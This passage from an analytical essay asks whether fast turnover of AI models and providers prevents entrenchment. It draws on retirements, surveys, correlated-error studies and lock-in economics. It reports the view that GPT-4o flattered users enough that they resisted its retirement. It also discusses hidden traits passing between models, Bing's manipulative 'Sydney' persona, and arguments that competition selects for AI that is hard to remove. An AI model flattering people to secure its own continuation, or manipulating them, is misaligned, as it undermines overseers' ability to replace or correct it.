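The comparison slightly favours the old models, because it counts V3 and R1 together and because DeepSeek had released the first version of V3.2 only at the end of September. The data also do not follow individual customers. Even so, the old models' share would have been far lower if DeepSeek had been able to switch them off everywhere, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.

DeepSeek can stop selling V3 through its own API, but it cannot recall the weights that other firms have downloaded. In the same study, 23 of the 29 hosts offered V3 or R1. If one host dropped the model, a customer could move to another or, with enough suitable chips, run the model itself.

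Open weights prevent a model's developer from ending a version everywhere at once, but most customers do not have the chips to run the model themselves, so they still need a host that finds it worthwhile to keep the old version running. Hosts retire open-weight models too. T-Systems planned to drop GLM 5.2 on 30 November 2026 in favour of GLM 5.3, and Databricks gives three months' notice before it retires a model that it sells by the token.

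OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to withdraw a model faster than usual over safety or security problems, and then all their customers lose it, including those who would have kept it. With an open-weight model, every host and every company running its own copy would have to make that decision separately, which can be a disadvantage when a version turns out to be dangerous.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

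The best-known dispute over a model retirement mainly involved consumers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised ample notice before any future retirement. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

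On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained about the short notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Companies using the model through the API were unaffected at the time.

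OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates how common attachment to the model was, because only paying subscribers could choose it. If 5% of daily users were subscribers, for example, 2% of subscribers were still using GPT-4o.

These users had little software to rebuild. Many preferred GPT-4o's manner, and some described having a relationship with it. A company could form a milder attachment if its staff liked how one version wrote, but the engineering and approvals described above are more likely to keep it from switching.

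VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a more worrying interpretation, that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. This would be a form of entrenchment that requires neither a technical obstacle nor any intention by the model. The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it.

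The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a closed version over its users' objections. But OpenAI had a newer model ready, and hardly anyone still used the old one. Withdrawing a version that its largest customers depended on would be much harder, especially if OpenAI had no replacement they could use.

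## Does turnover prevent entrenchment? The argument premise by premise

The surveys, payment records and usage data mostly show that companies change model versions quickly and providers more slowly, and that they add a second provider more often than they drop the first. The rates are much harder to compare because each source counts something different.

| Evidence | What it counts | Who it covers | Change of version | Change of provider |
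|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Buyers' answers | Start-ups and very large firms | 66% upgraded in a year | 11% switched in a year |
| Ramp, 2026 | Businesses that pay | US firms, many of them small or in technology | No data | About 4% of customers cancel each month, but at least 28.6% of businesses pay both leaders |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Tokens | App developers on OpenRouter | An entirely new top ten within ten months | Three providers led in turn |
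| Borri and colleagues, 2024–2026 | Accounts | OpenRouter users | About 5% still use a new model in week 12 | 6% to 13% still use a new provider in week 12 |
| VentureBeat, October 2026 | Buyers' answers | Firms with at least 100 employees | 47% replaced a model in a year, some perhaps with another provider's | No separate figure |

Suppose the insurer from the first section upgrades to a new Claude model and moves 40% of its letters to GPT. Menlo, Ramp and OpenRouter would each record this accurately but differently. Menlo would probably count the insurer as an upgrader, Ramp would count it as a customer of both companies, and OpenRouter would show a shift in tokens from Anthropic to OpenAI.

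Even when businesses adopt the cheapest models, they tend to add suppliers rather than replace them. Nearly all the businesses that pay for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models still pay OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), these businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the typical business paying for AI. They were therefore probably using the cheap models to do more, rather than to replace the expensive ones.

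Nearly all of these samples over-represent companies that are keen on AI. There is much less evidence about hospitals, banks and public bodies with a model deeply embedded in one critical process, where entrenchment seems most likely.

### The case that turnover is enough

In May 2026, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian described a software industry in which "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness". Kharazian also said the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding models was minimal.

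*Contested Ground* gives economic reasons to expect this. Three forces helped a few companies dominate search and social media: the services became more valuable as more people joined, user data improved the product, and free services left newcomers no room to undercut on price. The paper finds all three weak or absent in the market for AI models. For example, the insurer's summaries don't improve because other insurers use Claude. In 2023 OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead of its rivals, but by autumn 2024 many rival models had caught up with GPT-4 on a widely used test. Of the 281 people who answered the paper's survey question, 80.4% said their organisations used more than one model.

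That survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list, and only 0.5% of recipients responded. A firm that used both ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot might have been running OpenAI's models in both. One of the four economists has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft. The economists call it "uncertain" whether the competition will last.

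In its best form, the argument is that a provider whose model is worse, dearer or less safe soon loses work to a rival that its customers already know how to use. For that to prevent entrenchment, five things have to be true:

1. Companies can replace an AI system when they have good reason to.
2. What they replace is the thing that would otherwise become entrenched.
3. The replacement does not share the fault that made them leave.
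4. Competition does not favour systems that are hard to remove.
5. All of this stays true as agents take on more work.

### Can companies replace a system?

Companies have replaced many models, and in the VentureBeat survey the new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. But companies choose which systems get a new model. If the insurer has ten AI applications and replaces the model in the three easiest, its good record is weak evidence about how replacement would go in the other seven.

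Model retirements partly avoid this problem, because the deadline applies to hard applications as well as easy ones. But customers can usually move to the same provider's next model, so the deadline tests whether they can adapt to a new version in time, not whether they can leave the provider. A count of the applications that broke or closed at such a deadline would be very useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

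How easily a company can switch also depends on why it is leaving. A company that wants a cheaper model can keep the old one running until the new one is ready, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to choose between a system it knows is unsafe and no system at all. Only 6% of Zapier's respondents said they could lose their main AI vendor overnight without any interruption. There is fairly good evidence that companies can replace the model in an ordinary application over weeks or months, but hardly any about replacing a critical model in a hurry.

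### Are they replacing the right thing?

The insurer could change models every year and still be tied to a model family or its agent software. The evidence of turnover is strongest for model versions, weaker for providers, and very limited for applications and agent platforms.

Large companies seem to prefer stability in their applications. In a16z's January 2026 survey, 65% preferred products from established suppliers when available, because they trusted those suppliers, had already integrated their other systems with the products, and found them simpler to buy. Companies were also moving from tools they had built to applications they could buy, and an application's maker often chooses its model.

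Turnover among models may help entrench applications. When a better model appears, the application's maker can add it, as Harvey did for its law firms, so customers have one less reason to leave the application.

Applications do have rivals. In an earlier a16z survey, developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft Copilot dropped by 48 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, after they tried the coding tool Cursor. They may have been satisfied before only because they had nothing to compare it with. But disappointed users don't always leave. In January, a16z still found that GitHub Copilot, also owned by Microsoft, was the leading coding tool among large companies.

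### Does the replacement share the fault?

Replacing Claude with GPT won't fix the insurer's problem if both models overlook the same kind of injury. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same ordinary mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Having the same provider raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

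Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that the new model fails where the old one failed is:

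*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.08 and *ρ* = 0.56, this comes to about 60%, compared with 8% if the two models' errors were independent. Switching would fix about 40% of the old model's mistakes and add roughly as many new ones, because the models are equally accurate.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If 3% of the key's answers were wrong, good models would all appear to fail those questions together, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hard questions could also make models fail together, but Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, barely changed the result on these cases.

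Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of that correlation must come from surprises that no forecaster could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who both say 50% every time will have identical errors whatever happens.

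For some questions, switching to another model wouldn't help. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. For most questions, though, some model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A customer would still have to know which model to believe, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

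Replacing a model does provide some independence from the old one's failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The new model may not need to come from a new provider. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but also changing the vendor made no further measurable difference. The substitute model was also weaker, which may explain some of the reduction. Hossain and colleagues found the least overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a company switching to one would avoid many of its old mistakes but introduce a larger number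 of new ones.

All of these studies measure wrong answers. People worried about misalignment care more about whether a model could pass an unwanted tendency to its successor. Training data is one way this could happen. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, even though the data contained no mention of cats.

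Whether this works between different models is disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between small research models with different architectures, but it was far weaker than when teacher and student began as the same model. When they began as the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. With different architectures, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. Chance alone would rarely have produced a share above about 4%.

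If these results apply to commercial models, and providers train new models partly on the output of old ones, upgrading is more likely to preserve a hidden trait than switching providers. That is a reason to prefer switching providers, which enterprises do less often than upgrading.

Traits might also spread between providers through the public internet. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting were enough to bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. This is much less worrying than a model becoming Sydney unprompted, and the researchers consider the harm small.

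Switching providers should remove a fault specific to one company, such as a bug in its safety filter, but is less likely to remove one that comes from data or methods the whole industry shares. Before relying on a replacement, the insurer would need to test it for the fault that prompted the switch.

### Does competition reward being hard to remove?

Turnover could make AI systems harder to remove if the systems that spread are the ones customers find hardest to leave. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI because many developers make systems with different features, and competition determines which features become common. Hendrycks argues that this selection would favour "selfish" traits, which help an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to.

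Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies and culture, arguing that companies that refuse to hand decisions to AI lose out to companies that hand them over, and that ideas that are easy for AI systems to pass on crowd out others. They also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 warning that training can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence. Extending the argument to turnover among commercial models requires a further inference, which a simple example can illustrate.

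Suppose 1,000 companies are split evenly between two equally good models. Each month, 4% of the first model's customers move to the second, and 8% of the second's move to the first. The rates differ only because the first model is harder to remove; it might, for example, write code that other models struggle to maintain. After a year the first model would have about 630 customers, and eventually it would have 667. If nobody switched, it would still have 500. If providers then copied whatever features seemed to keep customers, the next generation of models would be harder to remove.

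The usual reply is that buyers choose on performance and price. Surveys support this, and a16z's respondents said they adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because of rapid gains in capability. Buyers may also take business away from a provider that exploits them. Ramp points out that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers use expensive models for simple jobs, but that Anthropic will lose market share if companies cut costs by sending those jobs elsewhere.

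This reply covers only half of the process, because a model's share depends on who leaves as well as on who arrives. In the example, neither model attracts customers by being hard to remove, but the one that is harder to remove still gains share. The surveys and usage data don't measure whether this is happening. Even a provider might not be able to tell from its own retention figures whether its customers are satisfied or stuck. To find out, researchers could measure how much work it takes to replace each of several models of similar quality, and repeat this with every new generation. Until someone does, any claim that models are or aren't being selected for being hard to remove is a guess.

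### Will the pattern hold as agents do more?

Competition for new customers can be intense in a market where existing customers are stuck. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that when leaving is difficult, suppliers gain power over the customers they already have, so they compete hard for new ones through introductory offers and price wars.

Suppose serving the insurer costs any provider £100,000 a year, and changing provider would cost the insurer £40,000. Once the insurer has chosen Anthropic, Anthropic can charge up to £140,000 in the second year before the insurer would do better to accept a rival's offer of £100,000. Every provider can foresee this, so they compete for the first year's contract by cutting their prices to as little as £60,000. Over two years the insurer pays £200,000, the same as if changing provider were free. An observer would see providers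 undercut each other in the first year and the insurer stay with Anthropic in the second.

Farrell and Klemperer conclude that this sort of competition can adequately replace ordinary competition. The insurer may well agree, since it got a £40,000 discount in return for being locked in. But claimants got no discount, and they are the ones who suffer if the insurer finds a fault in the model and keeps using it.

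Falling prices are therefore poor evidence that customers are free to leave. Ramp reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month this autumn, which could reflect cheaper technology, competition to sign up customers before they settle on a provider, or both. Cheap offers don't always hold customers. xAI subsidised a coding model and then fell out of OpenRouter's top five. Providers also publish their API prices, so they can't easily charge old customers more than new ones, except in negotiated contracts. This protects old customers while the market is growing fast and providers are competing for new ones, but it will protect them less when growth slows.

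Agents could make it harder for companies to leave a model provider. *Contested Ground* warns that AI products could regain the self-reinforcing advantages of search and social media as the products come to rely on companies' own data. Its survey found that 80.4% of organisations used several models, but only 47.4% used more than one cloud provider. Cloud computing is older, and companies have built more on top of it. If AI follows the same path, fewer companies may keep a second supplier ready.

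Much of the evidence for rapid turnover also comes from programming, where a developer can run the tests and see within minutes whether a new model works. A support agent's mistakes, such as misreading the refund policy, may not show up in any test. In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

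Better AI could also make leaving a provider easier. An agent that can do a day's programming unaided can probably rewrite the prompts, build the adapters and draft the tests needed to switch to another model, which would shorten the weeks of engineering that companies described to VentureBeat. It would help less with approvals, contracts and staff habits. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger, so the switching rates of 2025 and 2026 are a weak guide to those of 2030.

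### Removing a provider, a version or AI itself

"Turnover prevents entrenchment" can mean that no provider dominates, that no version lasts, or that society could remove AI from a function. Each of these claims can be true without the others. On Azure, old versions lost users quickly although nearly everyone used OpenAI. DeepSeek's V3 outlasted newer versions in a market with dozens of competing hosts. A society could also have many providers and short-lived models and still be unable to remove AI from a function.

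Suppose the insurer had 300 claims handlers in 2024 and changes AI provider every January after a competitive tender. A survey of switching would place it among the least locked-in customers. By 2032 it has 20 handlers, none of whom has ever assessed a claim without AI. Investigators then discover that every leading model underestimates a certain kind of injury, and the regulator asks insurers to assess those claims by hand. The insurer has too few handlers to comply, and changing providers won't help. If it can train 40 handlers a year, it will need seven years to get back to 300.

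The insurer needn't have planned any of this. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop building skills they expect AI to replace. The insurer might have stopped training handlers in 2027, well before AI could do the whole job. A rival that kept its 300 handlers as a precaution would have had higher costs every year and no benefit until the fault was discovered.

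Competition among providers makes dependence on AI more likely, because it makes AI cheaper and better, and each improvement raises the relative cost of keeping people who can do the work. The turnover argument, as David Sacks and others make it, is mainly about preventing any single company from gaining control, and the insurer's annual switch does guard against that. To find out whether it could also work without AI, the insurer would have to process a week's claims by hand every year and keep enough claims handlers to do it.
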